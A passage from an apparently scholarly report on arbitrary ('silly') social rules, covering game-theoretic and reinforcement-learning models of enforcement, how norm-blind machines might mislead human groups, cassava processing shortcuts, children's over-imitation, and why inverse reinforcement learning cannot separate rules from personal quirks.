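To put a figure on these mistakes, suppose that signalling is free and that a group is equally likely to have 60% or 40% punishers. Staying forever is worth 20 × 0.1 = 2 in the good group and −2 in the bad one. A member who knew which group they were in would stay in the good one and leave the bad one at once, for an average of 1. A member who could never learn anything would average 0, whether they stayed or left. Real members learn as they go, so their average falls somewhere in between. The difference between 1 and their average is called the value of perfect information, because it is what they would gain from being told at the start which group they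 were in.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when *c* = 0 this shortfall goes to zero as *d* approaches 1, whatever belief the member starts with. Their proof uses a simple plan in which the member takes part in 1/√(1 − *d*) interactions, then decides once and for all whether to stay. On average, (1 − *d*) × 1/√(1 − *d*) = √(1 − *d*) of those interactions are important. At a density of 0.99 the plan takes ten interactions, of which 0.1 on average is important. At 0.9999 it takes a hundred, of which 0.01 is important. As the density approaches 1, the number of signals the member sees grows without limit, while the risk it takes to see them shrinks toward zero. The best possible plan must do at least as well, so the loss from uncertainty about enforcement also goes to zero.

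The result does not hold for costly signals. A punisher who followed the same plan at a density of 0.9999 would incur *c* a hundred times before deciding.

### Groups under stress

To see what happens when signals do reduce members' payoffs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each combination of settings. Each time step was long enough for one important interaction, so at a density of 0.9 it included ten interactions in total. A group counted as surviving if at least two members were left.

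The first groups had nothing to learn. The true share of punishers was 0.6, and members already held the firm belief Beta(30, 20), which has a standard deviation of only 0.07. A member would have to meet eleven non-punishers in a row before their estimate fell below one half. Silly rules only harmed these groups. The denser the rules, the more members a group lost and the more likely it was to collapse, especially when signals greatly reduced members' payoffs.

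This follows from a single punisher's payoffs. Each important interaction brings in 0.1 on average, but there are 1/(1 − *d*) interactions in all for every important one, and the punisher has to signal in each. Staying is therefore worthwhile only if *c*, the amount the punisher loses per signal, is below 0.1 × (1 − *d*). If *c* is 0.02, the density must be below 0.8. In the simulations with that value of *c*, the densest groups collapsed rapidly, while the sparsest kept their size to the end. Non-punishers lose nothing by signalling, so punishers have more reason to leave, and each one who leaves makes the group worse for everyone else.

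In a second set of simulations, the share of punishers stayed at 0.6 but members lost confidence in it, as might happen after a rumour or the arrival of many strangers. Their belief was now Beta(1.2, 0.8), the uncertain one from the example above. When signals were only a small burden, about 75% of the groups with a density of 0.9 survived 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often, and the survivors lost most of their members before stabilising. Silly rules therefore reduced the damage from lost confidence, though even the groups with the most silly rules lost many people who would have done better to stay.

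Finally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined the shaky belief with a real failure of enforcement by lowering the share of punishers to 0.4. Each signal lowered payoffs by only 0.0005. Most of the dense groups broke up within a few time steps, while the sparse ones took much longer. The researchers count the faster breakup as a second advantage, which they call adaptability, because members of a group with so few punishers lose by staying. Both advantages arise because people who can see how well their group enforces its rules are more likely to stay or leave when they should. But the model has no penalty for leaving. A villager who would have to give up home and relatives might prefer a group that took longer to fall apart and had time to recover.

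The benefit of silly rules depends heavily on the assumption that the same people enforce both kinds of rule. If neighbours who police each other's clothes ignored theft, nobody could judge from their remarks about hats whether property was safe. The model rules this out by assuming that each member punishes violations of both kinds of rule or of neither. It also leaves out the time and effort of obeying silly rules, such as the hours that Awá men spend over the smoking grill, because only the scofflaws, who are not members, choose whether to obey. If the model counted that effort, fewer of the silly rules would benefit the group.

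Later papers sometimes present the conclusion as settled. *Reading the Room* (2026), which tests whether language models can learn made-up norms, says silly norms play an important role in stabilising social order and cites the 2018 model alongside Boyd and Richerson. The simulations show how silly rules could have this effect, but they contain no data from human groups. Boyd and Richerson's result does not supply that evidence, because it concerns the effect of punishment on norms and not the reverse.

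### The berry experiments

In the legibility model, group members know from the start how to punish and which acts to punish. Köster and colleagues asked how agents would acquire these skills. They used reinforcement learning to train small neural networks as agents in a simulated landscape with edible berries of 24 colours. Each agent sees only the pixels around it and can only move, turn and fire a "punishing beam". It starts with no concept of a rule, a berry or another agent.

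One colour of berry is poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 time steps after the agent eats one, and from then on every berry is worth less. Working out which earlier action caused a later loss is called the credit assignment problem. It is hard here because the agent will have eaten many other berries in the meantime.

A taboo can make the penalty come sooner after the act. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the others see it change colour, though it cannot see the mark itself. Any agent that then hits the marked agent with the beam collects a reward, and the mark disappears.

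| Event | Points for the agent that acts | Points for the agent it hits |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a berry | +4 | |
| Eating a berry once poison has set in | +1 | |
| Firing at an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 |
| Firing at a marked agent | +15 | −35 |

The group loses 20 points when a marked agent is punished and 55 when an unmarked one is. But the agent that punishes a marked one gains almost as much as it would from four berries. An agent that eats a taboo but harmless berry gains at most 4 points and loses 35 if it is punished, so it does better to leave the berry alone once the risk of punishment is above 4/35, or about 11%.

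Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. The first had no taboo. The second had a single important rule, a taboo on eating the poisonous berry. The third added a taboo on a harmless berry, with the same mark and penalty for eating it. They trained fifteen separate populations under each of the two conditions with taboos. Each population had twelve agents, eight of which took part in each episode of 1,000 time steps.

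Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one, they first stopped firing at unmarked agents, which was a pure loss. Then they got better at hitting marked ones, and successful punishments rose steeply. They began to avoid the taboo berries only after that, because an agent could not learn that a berry was forbidden until the others had learned to punish reliably. As the agents learned to avoid the berries, punishments fell again.

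The silly rule sped up this sequence. With two kinds of taboo berry, agents broke the rules more often early on, which gave them more chances to practise punishing. They later spent less time poisoned than agents with only the important rule. In the later stages they also ate fewer taboo berries in total, although twice as many kinds were taboo.

Köster and colleagues explain this by a difference between enforcing and obeying. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whatever the agent has done, so practice on one rule improves enforcement of all of them. Obeying has to be learned separately for each rule, because the agent must learn to recognise each forbidden berry. In an article for Google DeepMind, they add that the result is only possible because the agents in their simulation learn. In a conventional game-theoretic model, a player simply selects "punish" and doesn't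 get better at it with practice.

The researchers tested what individual agents had learned by taking copies from different stages of training and putting each one in an empty room with a single object. Agents from populations with the silly rule were quicker to punish a marked agent and slower to approach the poisonous berry. The test removed the influence of the rest of the population, which affects every agent's behaviour in the full landscape.

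### How large the gain was

Avoiding poison does not guarantee a higher total reward, because punishment also uses up points. The silly rule increased total reward only temporarily. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). After correction for ten comparisons, only the differences in the fourth and fifth remain significant. In the abstract of the published paper, they write without qualification that the extra taboo improves overall returns.

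*Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), an earlier manuscript of the paper, acknowledges in its discussion that the group's prosperity improved only in the intermediate stages of learning. It suggests that the burden of maintaining a useless norm may be the reason, and calls such burdens a "strong counterweight" to the usefulness of silly rules in the real world. The published version omits this passage from its discussion, but its results section still places the benefit in the middle of training.

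The manuscript reports the same test results as the published paper but calls the first two significant periods the third and fourth, which may only reflect a different way of counting. The two versions differ more substantively on the correlation between early punishment and later health. Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth, with a correlation of −0.79 in both versions. For populations with the silly rule, the correlation is −0.5 (p = 0.057) in the manuscript and −0.39 (p = 0.15) in the published paper, neither of which is significant by the usual standard. Köster and colleagues observe that these populations all punished a lot and were seldom poisoned, and this lack of variation makes a correlation hard to detect. That is plausible, and the comparison between conditions does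 not depend on it, but the correlation supports the explanation less than it first seemed to.

A still earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), describes a further benefit. After agents had learned to fire only at marked targets, some populations with only the important rule went back to firing at everyone, but no population that also had the silly rule did. The researchers note that such relapses are common in reinforcement learning with neural networks, so it is unclear whether people relapse in a similar way.

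In the same version, the advantage of the silly rule changed with the number of agents (six to ten), the number of berry colours (16 to 28) and the delay before the poison worked (50 to 150 time steps). It tended to be larger in crowded landscapes, where agents witness more violations, and where the poison was harder to identify. But it did not grow steadily, and it was largest with eight agents, the number used in the main experiment. Whether a silly rule benefits a group therefore depends on such conditions, and nobody has measured the corresponding ones in a human group.

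A group can make up a silly rule whenever it likes, but it can add a useful rule only if it has found out what causes some harm, which may be difficult. This is the 2021 manuscript's answer to the objection that a second useful rule would give agents just as much practice and also prevent some harm. The answer is reasonable, but it assumes that people are short of practice. Children presumably are, but an adult who has enforced rules for decades may have little left to learn, just as the trained agents gained nothing measurable from the silly rule by the end.

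Köster and colleagues also built into their simulation much of what a full explanation would have to account for. The program decided which berries were taboo, marked the offenders and gave agents a "hefty reward" for punishing them. Without that reward, agents would have lost 20 points with every shot and learned not to fire. The researchers say they have not shown that punishment would evolve, nor that silly rules evolved because groups benefit from them. They suggest that the reward might come from punishing those who fail to punish, as in Boyd and Richerson's model, but they did not simulate this.

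### Machines that ignore silly rules

If silly rules inform people about enforcement, a machine that ignores them might harm a group without breaking any important rule. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a proposal for designing AI systems and institutions together, warns that widespread use of "norm-blind agents" could weaken the informal understandings and mutual expectations that sustain social order, but it does not measure the risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had asked a more exact question at the end of their 2018 paper. If large numbers of artificial agents that ignore silly rules joined a human group, as self-driving cars join human drivers on a highway, would the effect on the group be the same as that of a drop in the density of silly rules? They left the question for future research, but their model can be used to work out an answer.

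The effect of machines ignoring silly rules depends first on how they ignore them. In the model, rule-breakers are outsiders, and members learn about enforcement from signals that come before any breach. A machine that merely broke silly rules would therefore not deprive members of information. Outside the model, people rarely announce in advance that they will object, so others have to judge by what happens after a breach. If onlookers scold the machine as they would a person, they show that people still enforce the rule, and in the berry experiments the extra violation would even provide useful practice at enforcement. If they let it pass because scolding a machine seems pointless, a newcomer may conclude that nobody cares about the rule.

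Suppose that machines make up a quarter of the group in the model, and that they are as likely as people to enforce important rules but do not help to enforce silly ones. Suppose also that people recognise the machines and disregard them whenever the rule is silly. At a density of 0.9, a person has nine silly interactions for each important one, and about a quarter of the nine now reveal nothing. The group therefore learns as slowly as one with a density of 0.87. The loss is small, since someone who starts from Beta(1.2, 0.8) would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 after ten interactions instead of 0.14. If nine in every ten members were machines, the effective density would fall to 0.47 and the standard deviation would be 0.22, about the same as after one observation. The group would also be worse off than one that really had fewer silly rules, because its punishers would still bear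 the burden of signalling in every interaction.

The outcome is much worse if people treat the machines like any other member. They would then take each machine that lets a silly violation pass for a non-punisher, and they would assume that it lets important violations pass too. In the long run a person's estimate of *θ* settles at

*d* × *s* + (1 − *d*) × *i*,

where *s* is the share of members who enforce silly rules and *i* the share who enforce important ones. Only *i* determines whether the group is worth belonging to. The table gives the results for a density of 0.9 when 60% of the people are punishers, a quarter of the members are machines and signals cost next to nothing.

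| What the machines enforce | Estimated share of punishers | True share for important rules | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of rule, as often as people do | 60% | 60% | Stay, rightly |
| Important rules only, as often as people do | 46.5% | 60% | Leave, wrongly |
| Nothing | 45% | 45% | Leave, rightly |
| Silly rules only, always | 67.5% | 45% | Stay, wrongly |

Machines that enforce only important rules would thus drive people out of a sound group. More observations would not correct the estimate, because every interaction involving a silly rule would give the same misleading evidence. Silly rules, which otherwise protect the group against false alarms, would cause one here, and a group with more of them would be affected more. At a density of 0.9, the estimate drops below one half once machines make up about 19% of the members, whereas at a density of 0.5 they must make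 up a third. If the machines stayed while people left, the machines' share would rise with each departure and the estimate would fall further.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also left open whether silly rules would lose their value as signals if robots learned to enforce them. In the last row's calculation, the signals would mislead people. A group whose robots complained about every bare head but ignored theft would look well policed, so its members would stay even though staying left them worse off. On the model's assumptions, a machine avoids misleading people only if it enforces silly rules as reliably as it enforces important ones.

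Which of these cases is realistic depends on whether people treat a machine's behaviour as evidence about the group. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment, based on economic games, in which people responded to the group's behaviour the same way whether a member was labelled human or AI. This suggests that people may not discount a machine's behaviour as readily as the milder case requires. But the games tested cooperation, and a member who fails to cooperate leaves the others worse off. People may more readily excuse a machine for overlooking a dress code, particularly if they think it was never built to notice one.

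*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of machines in a community with arbitrary rules. It placed a newcomer controlled by a language model among five to nine simulated residents who already had a rule, such as a zone nobody may enter or a particular shape for the queue. When the newcomer used a weaker model, the residents took longer routes to their goals and earned less reward on average. Ignorance of the rule was probably not the only reason, since several of these models also failed at most of their own errands and may just have been in the way. The residents followed fixed scripts and held no beliefs about how well their community enforced its rules, so the experiment could not show whether a careless newcomer would reduce residents' confidence in that enforcement.

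## Copying actions whose purpose cannot be seen

The reasons given so far for following an arbitrary rule apply even to an agent that knows the rule has no useful effect, but a newcomer seldom knows this. A machine that watches an Awá man smoke his feathers cannot tell whether the smoke has an effect that only shows after months of use, so if it drops every step that looks useless, it may drop one that matters.

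### Manioc

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this argument well known in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) with the example of manioc, or cassava, a starchy root. Some varieties contain enough cyanide to poison people, and Tukanoan women in the Amazon spend about a quarter of their day removing it. Mercier and Morin explain in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* that the early steps, through boiling, remove most of the cyanide and the bitterness, and anyone who skipped them would soon feel ill. The women then leave the manioc to rest for a few days. This removes the small remainder, which causes no immediate sickness but can eventually lead to goitre or nerve damage.

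A Tukanoan who wondered whether the waiting was necessary would have had little evidence, because the method worked and hardly anyone fell ill. If people had skipped the last step and developed goitres years later, they would have had trouble tracing the illness to the manioc. Henrich concludes that natural selection has favoured people who often trust inherited practices over their own intuitions and experience.

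The argument has the same form as the compliance inequality. Let *c* be the cost of copying a step, *p* the learner's estimate of the probability that the step prevents some harm, and *H* the size of that harm. Copying is worthwhile when

*c* < *p* × *H*.

If the harm is a hundred times as bad as the effort, a probability just above 1% is enough.

Leaving the step out as an experiment lowers *p* only if the harm would show. Suppose the learner starts with *p* at 20%, and leaving out a useful step would cause visible harm half the time. After five omissions without harm, Bayes's rule gives

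0.2 × 0.5⁵ / (0.2 × 0.5⁵ + 0.8) ≈ 0.008,

or 0.8%, and the learner can drop the step. If the harm showed after only one omission in a hundred, the same five trials would leave *p* at 19%. Someone experimenting with the last step of manioc processing is in this second position, much like the agents in the berry experiments, whose poison took effect only after a delay.

The argument supports copying under uncertainty, but gives no reason to copy once the learner knows that *p* is zero. If the machine shot thousands of smoked and unsmoked arrows over several years and found no difference, any remaining reason to smoke the feathers would have to come from the villagers. The argument is also weaker among people who copy everything, because useless steps survive as easily as useful ones, so the age of a practice is poor evidence that it works.

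Mercier and Morin doubt that the Tukanoans copy blindly. They asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the research on Tukanoan manioc, whether the last step, waiting, affects the taste. Dufour replied that the delay improves fermentation, which gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer. Waiting also takes time but little effort. Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may have acquired the taste only after generations of copying, and they suggest testing this by offering people from various cultures bread made with and without the delay.

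Their objection is about why Tukanoans keep the step, and it doesn't make skipping the step any safer. A visitor who skipped the wait because he disliked sour bread and thought taste was the only reason for waiting would still eat the remaining cyanide.

### Shortcuts in Zaire

Manioc, or cassava, is also an example of the harm that can follow when people shorten an inherited method. According to the Fogarty International Center, the Portuguese brought bitter cassava from the Amazon to the Congo basin in 1558. In *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, Banea, Poulter and Rosling compared villages in two regions in 1989. Konzo, a disease that abruptly and permanently paralyses both legs, affected villages in Bandundu but not the villages they studied in Bas-Zaire.

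Women in Bandundu soaked their roots for four or five nights until 1975, when a new highway brought traders from the capital. The traders asked for roots soaked for only two or three nights, because well-soaked ones broke up on the lorries. Later, women in a hurry to sell cut the soaking to one or two nights, and in dry seasons their families often ate these roots too. In Bas-Zaire, women considered four nights the absolute minimum. Nearly all of the 20 women interviewed there mentioned a minimum time as a test of whether the roots were ready. None of the 50 interviewed in Bandundu did, and they relied on signs such as floating roots and bubbles.

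The researchers then asked two local women to process roots using three of the shortcuts, and measured how much cyanide the resulting flour could release.

| Shortcut | Soaking | Drying | Cyanide equivalents per kilogram of dry flour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole roots | One night | Four days | 115 mg |
| Small pieces | One night | Part of a day, still damp | 26 mg |
| Small pieces | Two nights | One day, fully dry | 185 mg |

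The level considered safe was 10 mg. The small pieces contained seven times as much poison after a second night of soaking, which might be expected to make them safer. Banea and colleagues explain that the softer roots dried quickly, which stopped the chemical breakdown before it had finished, whereas the firmer ones stayed damp long enough for it to continue. They suggest that the advice for regions like Bandundu may simply be "Stick to grandmother's methods."

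These findings show it is hard to predict which shortcut is dangerous, but they do not show that people follow traditions blindly. The women in Bandundu knew that briefly soaked roots could cause vertigo and vomiting within hours, but they took the risk because they were poor and needed to sell. People in Bas-Zaire were less poor, and their staple was a steamed product that required soft, well-soaked roots. This requirement, like the taste of Tukanoan bread, gave people an everyday reason to keep a step that also protected them from a less obvious harm.

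### Children and puzzle boxes

Children copy useless steps even when they can see what each step does. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* contrasts them with chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, which skip any action they identify as irrelevant and go straight for the reward. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) named the children's behaviour "overimitation" in *The hidden structure of overimitation*. They proposed that a child who watches an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object automatically but mistakenly assumes that every action is needed to produce the result.

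An experimenter first trained 63 children, aged three to five, to spot useless actions. He took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers, for example by tapping a jar with a feather and then unscrewing the lid. He asked the children which actions were necessary and which were silly, and praised correct answers. He then showed them largely transparent "puzzle objects" that each held a toy turtle. As he opened them, he added useless actions, such as removing a bolt from one and turning a wire basket on another. He told each child to get the turtle out however they wanted, and left the room.

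The children copied many of the useless actions. The researchers compared them with 62 children who had the same training but never saw the puzzle objects opened. Children who saw a demonstration had 147 times the odds of working the useless mechanism on one object, 22 times on the second and 5 times on the third. Children who had done best in the training copied as much as the others.

Lyons and colleagues then tried to remove any social reason for copying. They told the children that the experiment was over, and the experimenter, who seemed to be in a rush, asked them to check whether the turtles were back in place. Copying fell significantly for only one of the three objects, and even for that object it was four times as common as among children who had seen no demonstration. The researchers also warned another 29 children that the adult might do something "silly and extra" and told them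 to leave it out. These children copied about as often as those who had not been warned, but only about 15 of them saw each object, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of the warning.

In the last test, the adult performed a useless action on one half of an object and a useful action on the other. Children copied the useless action much more often when a connector joined the halves than when a gap separated them (p = 0.04). Without the connector, they performed it no more often than would be expected from chance handling. The gap would matter to children looking for causes, since even infants expect objects to affect each other only by contact, but not to children copying merely to join in a game.

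Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues later argued that the same habit generally leads children to accurate beliefs about objects they cannot understand by looking. Over-imitation would then be a side effect of a policy that is sensible in cases like manioc.

### Mistaken causes or inferred norms

The main rival explanation is that children take the useless action to be a norm, part of how one is supposed to do the task. The difference is important for an agent that learns from people. A child who has misread the causes should stop once she learns that the step does nothing, whereas a child who has inferred a norm may continue, and may correct others who leave the step out. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) concluded that their results favoured the norm explanation over causal confusion.

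*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* reports evidence that is hard to reconcile with the view that children copy useless actions because they mistakenly think the actions are needed. The researchers used familiar objects so that the children had little to work out, but 62% still copied a useless action at least once, and copying increased with age. Afterwards, the children who had copied an action rated it as more irrational than the other children did.

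Schleihauf, Mombaur and Pauen (2020) showed 107 five- and six-year-olds an inefficient way to get a reward from a box, then an efficient way, then the inefficient way again. The children copied whichever way they had just seen. By the third round they had already opened the box without the useless actions, so they could hardly have believed those actions were necessary. They also copied a humanoid robot as readily as a person, which means that a robot that performs useless actions could pass them on to children.

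Other findings suggest that causal mistakes still play a part. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* reports more copying when the adult uses the same tool for the useless and the useful action, presumably because a tool that works once looks useful throughout. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment over-imitated regardless of social interaction. The paper suggests that this fits a strategy of copying everything first and refining later.

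The two explanations together fit the evidence better than either does alone. In the dual-process study, children copied kind and unkind models equally at first, but preferred the kind ones once they knew the task had more than one solution. A child may therefore start copying a step because it might be necessary, and continue for social reasons after learning that it is not.

### A norm from a single action

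Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, tested how little evidence children need before they treat an action as a norm. In the second of two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds, an adult rummaged in a bag of rubbish, laughed at what she found and did something odd with it, such as using a piece of wood to push a damaged snail shell along. A puppet that had been asleep then achieved much the same result differently, by laying the wood on top of the shell and pushing. The researchers counted how many times out of four trials the child objected.

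In one condition, the adult made eye contact with the child and showed them the action. In another, a stranger at the next table did it on purpose without addressing the child. In the last, she did it by accident and said "Oops!" The first experiment was similar, but the objects came from the adult's own bag and some were made to look like tools.

| How the adult acted | Mean protests out of four, objects from her own bag | Mean protests out of four, rubbish |
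|---|---|---|
| Showed the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| On purpose, without addressing the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| By accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In both experiments, the accidental condition differed significantly from the other two, but showing the action and merely doing it on purpose did not differ significantly from each other. Schmidt and colleagues call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists", who infer what everyone ought to do from what someone did. The adult had visibly made the action up on the spot, so in this report's terms the children mistook a quirk for a norm.

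That description fits only a minority of the trials. With the rubbish, children who had seen a deliberate action objected about one time in five. The researchers suggest that some were too shy to intervene. The researchers also counted as protest not only normative statements such as "You should not do it this way!" but also "Like this!" and telling the adult that the puppet was doing it differently. A child could say either of the last two without thinking that the puppet had broken a rule.

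Children even enforce rules they have just invented. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, asked 128 five-year-olds to devise a way to play with a toy, then had a new puppet play with it differently. The children protested at similar rates whether they had invented the game with others or had invented and played it alone. A group of 64 three-year-olds also protested, though less often. A child who made up the game alone had no evidence that anyone else played it that way, so protest by itself is poor evidence that a child has detected a group norm.

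### Heyes's account and its critics

Many researchers think that natural selection gave humans a special mechanism that detects norms, stores them and motivates people to enforce them. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that ordinary learning is enough to explain what young children do. A child who gets a hug for giving away a toy learns to share in the same way she learns to reach for things. With enough repetition, sharing becomes a habit or a pleasure in itself.

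Heyes explains early protest in a similar way. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar, and unexpected events are often unpleasant. A child who has just seen an adult push a shell one way is uncomfortable when the puppet pushes it another way. She has also learned that words like "No!" and "must" change what others do, so she can object without any idea of a rule. Heyes thinks children only later learn to reason about what is allowed or required, mainly through conversation, much as they learn to read.

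Familiarity alone does not easily explain the results of the accidental condition. The children saw the same movement in all three conditions, so the puppet's alternative should have been equally jarring in each, yet they seldom objected after an accident. Heyes can reply that adults reward children for copying deliberate actions more often than for copying accidents. If so, children should readily learn to copy careless actions when someone rewards them for it. Heyes also proposes two other experiments. One would make the puppet's action as familiar as the adult's, which should reduce protest if Heyes is right. The other would reward children beforehand for doing the opposite of an adult, which should make them object when the puppet copies the adult. If children are applying rules, neither change should have much effect. These experiments have not been run, so both explanations of the protests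 remain possible.

Heyes also cites brain studies in which people learned whether others agreed with their judgments of faces or music. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, as food and money do. This conflicts with Leibo and colleagues' view that a sanction differs in kind from a reward. But agreeing about music is closer to following a fashion than to obeying a norm, and a sanction could both be rewarding and carry a message.

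*Young children enforce social norms* takes an opposing view, that individual motives do not easily explain why preschool children correct others and that a growing identification with their cultural group is a likelier reason. Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022), in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, also starts from reinforcement learning but thinks something must be added to it. On this account, great apes can reason about means and ends, but their motivations are too self-centred to support general rules that they would enforce even to their own detriment. Humans could represent social norms only because such reasoning evolved together with shared intentionality, the capacity to form goals and intentions jointly with others. Heyes agrees that adults have more than ordinary learning, so this disagreement is largely about where the rest comes from.

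Another objection is that even if people first learned to think about norms from each other, evolution would have favoured genes that made this learning easier, until the ability became innate. Heyes answers with research on fear. Snakes attract attention more readily than flowers do, but people learn to fear both by the same process, so evolution seems to have changed what people notice without changing how they learn. The answer is reasonable, but it draws a conclusion about norms from research on other abilities.

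### What makes children selective

Effort makes some difference to how closely children copy an action. 78% of the children who copied the useless turn of the wire basket after seeing the adult use an awkward handle found an easier way to turn it. The red-light experiments of Gächter and colleagues showed that adults weigh costs too.

Context also affects how much children copy. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) reasoned that children who had inferred a norm should copy less in a new context, because a norm, unlike a cause, applies only within a particular activity. The children did copy less when the context differed from that of the demonstration. Marsh (2019) found that children copied more with new boxes than with familiar ones, as one would expect if they copy partly because they are unsure how something works. They also copied more when the experimenter watched or left the room than when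 she turned away, perhaps because turning away suggested she had lost interest.

Children also treat common behaviour as a sign of what is right. Heyes describes a study in which children aged four to thirteen heard that a group usually listened to one kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, with comments such as "that's not allowed", although nobody had mentioned a rule. Explicit talk of rules made no apparent difference in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, where children protested as much after coming up with "a way to play" as after creating a game with rules.

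None of these cues would stop a child from copying the arrow-maker's humming, because he hums on purpose, while doing something unfamiliar, and humming takes hardly any effort.

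## Why demonstrations alone do not separate rules from quirks

A child who copies an arrow maker's humming has seen him make a few arrows. A machine could record him making thousands and still be unable to determine whether the humming, or the smoking of the feathers, was his own habit or a rule of the village. It also needs a model of how a person's motives lead to behaviour, which inverse reinforcement learning requires a designer to specify.

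### One weight for several motives

Suppose the machine assumes that the arrow-maker pursues the reward

R(s, a) = R_task(s, a) + w·φ(s, a),

where *s* is his situation and *a* is what he does in it. R_task measures how much the action contributes to a good arrow, minus the effort. The feature φ equals 1 if the action includes the odd detail and 0 if it does not, and the weight *w* is what the detail is worth to him.

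The machine also needs an assumption about how he chooses, since nobody picks the best action every time. A common one is

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions *a′* open to him. Q(s, a) is the total reward he can expect if he does *a* now and continues in the same manner. The number β measures how reliably he chooses the better action. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and as β grows he almost always takes the best action.

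Suppose the detail is smoking the feathers, which takes 1 unit of effort and affects nothing later. Smoking them is then worth *w* − 1 more than skipping it, and the odds that he does so are exp(β(*w* − 1)) to 1. If he smokes the feathers on 95% of his arrows, the odds are 19 to 1. The logarithm of 19 is 2.94, so the machine infers that *w* is 3.94 if it assumes β = 1, but 2.47 if it assumes β = 2. Even the estimated size of *w* therefore depends on an assumption about how carefully he chooses.

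The weight is a total, though, and he could have several motives:

*w* = *t* + *h* + *q* × *z*.

Here *t* is the pleasure he takes in smoked feathers and *h* is the discomfort of breaking a habit. The last term is the expected sanction he avoids, where *q* is the chance of a sanction and *z* is its size (*s* now stands for the situation). A man who likes smoked feathers may have *t* = 3.94 and no other motive. A man who acts only from habit may have *h* = 3.94, and a man who only fears his neighbours may face a 40% chance of a sanction of size 9.85, for an expected sanction of 3.94. All three smoke 95% of their arrows. Their choices depend only on the total, so the machine cannot tell from any record of those choices which man it is watching.

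The machine does worse if its designers never thought of the detail. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, give a robot a list of features and let it estimate both their weights and how randomly the person chooses, which they treat as a measure of expertise. This is sensible for beginners, whose mistakes would otherwise look like preferences. But if smoked feathers are missing from the list, the model treats smoking them as wasted effort and can never give it a probability above one half. If the man smokes the feathers 95% of the time and the machine sees no other choices, the best fit is β = 0, so the machine would conclude that a man carefully following a rule is choosing at random.

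### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

So far we have assumed that the machine knows the value of the task itself. Usually it has to infer the whole reward, and several theorems describe how many rewards remain possible even when it knows a person's behaviour perfectly. How many remain depends on what the machine can assume about how the person chooses.

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumes a person who never makes a mistake. It characterises all the rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is one of them, because it makes all actions equally good. To exclude such answers, Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a convenient way to pick one reward, but a wide margin is not evidence that the chosen reward is the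 person's motive.

Someone who makes occasional mistakes reveals more, since the frequency of a mistake indicates how bad it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study such a person and assume that the machine knows the exact probability of every choice, the consequences of every action, the discount factor γ and the amount of randomness λ, which corresponds to 1/β. They prove that the machine can assign any value *v*(s) it likes to each situation and still find exactly one reward that fits:

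f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s).

Here π(a | s) is the observed probability of the action, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to situation *s′*. With *n* situations and *k* actions, there are *nk* rewards to find, but the probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so the observed behaviour gives only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers. That is why the machine can choose the remaining *n* values freely.

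If it sets them all to zero and λ to 1, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. For the arrow-maker, this gives −0.05 for smoking and −3.00 for skipping, a difference of 2.94 as before. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a trivial estimator. It fits perfectly but only restates how often he did each thing.

Other choices of *v* shift reward between an act and its result. Suppose the man gets 3.94 from the act of smoking, minus 1 for the effort. Another man makes the same effort and gets nothing from the act, but gains 4.15 one step later from having smoked feathers. With γ = 0.95, that later gain is worth 3.94 when he acts, so both men smoke 95% of their arrows. Then the firewood gets wet and half of all attempts fail. The first man still lights the grill for 95% of his arrows, but the second does so for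 only 73%, because his expected gain has halved while the effort still subtracts 1.

A similar shift can make a fear of sanctions look like a taste. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues let the reward depend on both an action and what happens after it. They prove that even unlimited demonstrations from a person who follows the choice formula leave the reward undetermined in two ways. Reward can move between earlier and later steps, as with the wet firewood. It can also move between the possible outcomes of one action, as long as the average stays the same.

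Suppose neighbours object to 40% of unsmoked arrows. A man who minds only the objections loses 9.85 each time they object, which averages 3.94 per unsmoked arrow. A man who dislikes unsmoked feathers and doesn't care about objections loses 3.94 on every unsmoked arrow, so the two men behave alike. A machine that knew how often neighbours object would have learned about the rule from the neighbours, but it still could not tell from a man's choices whether he cares what they think.

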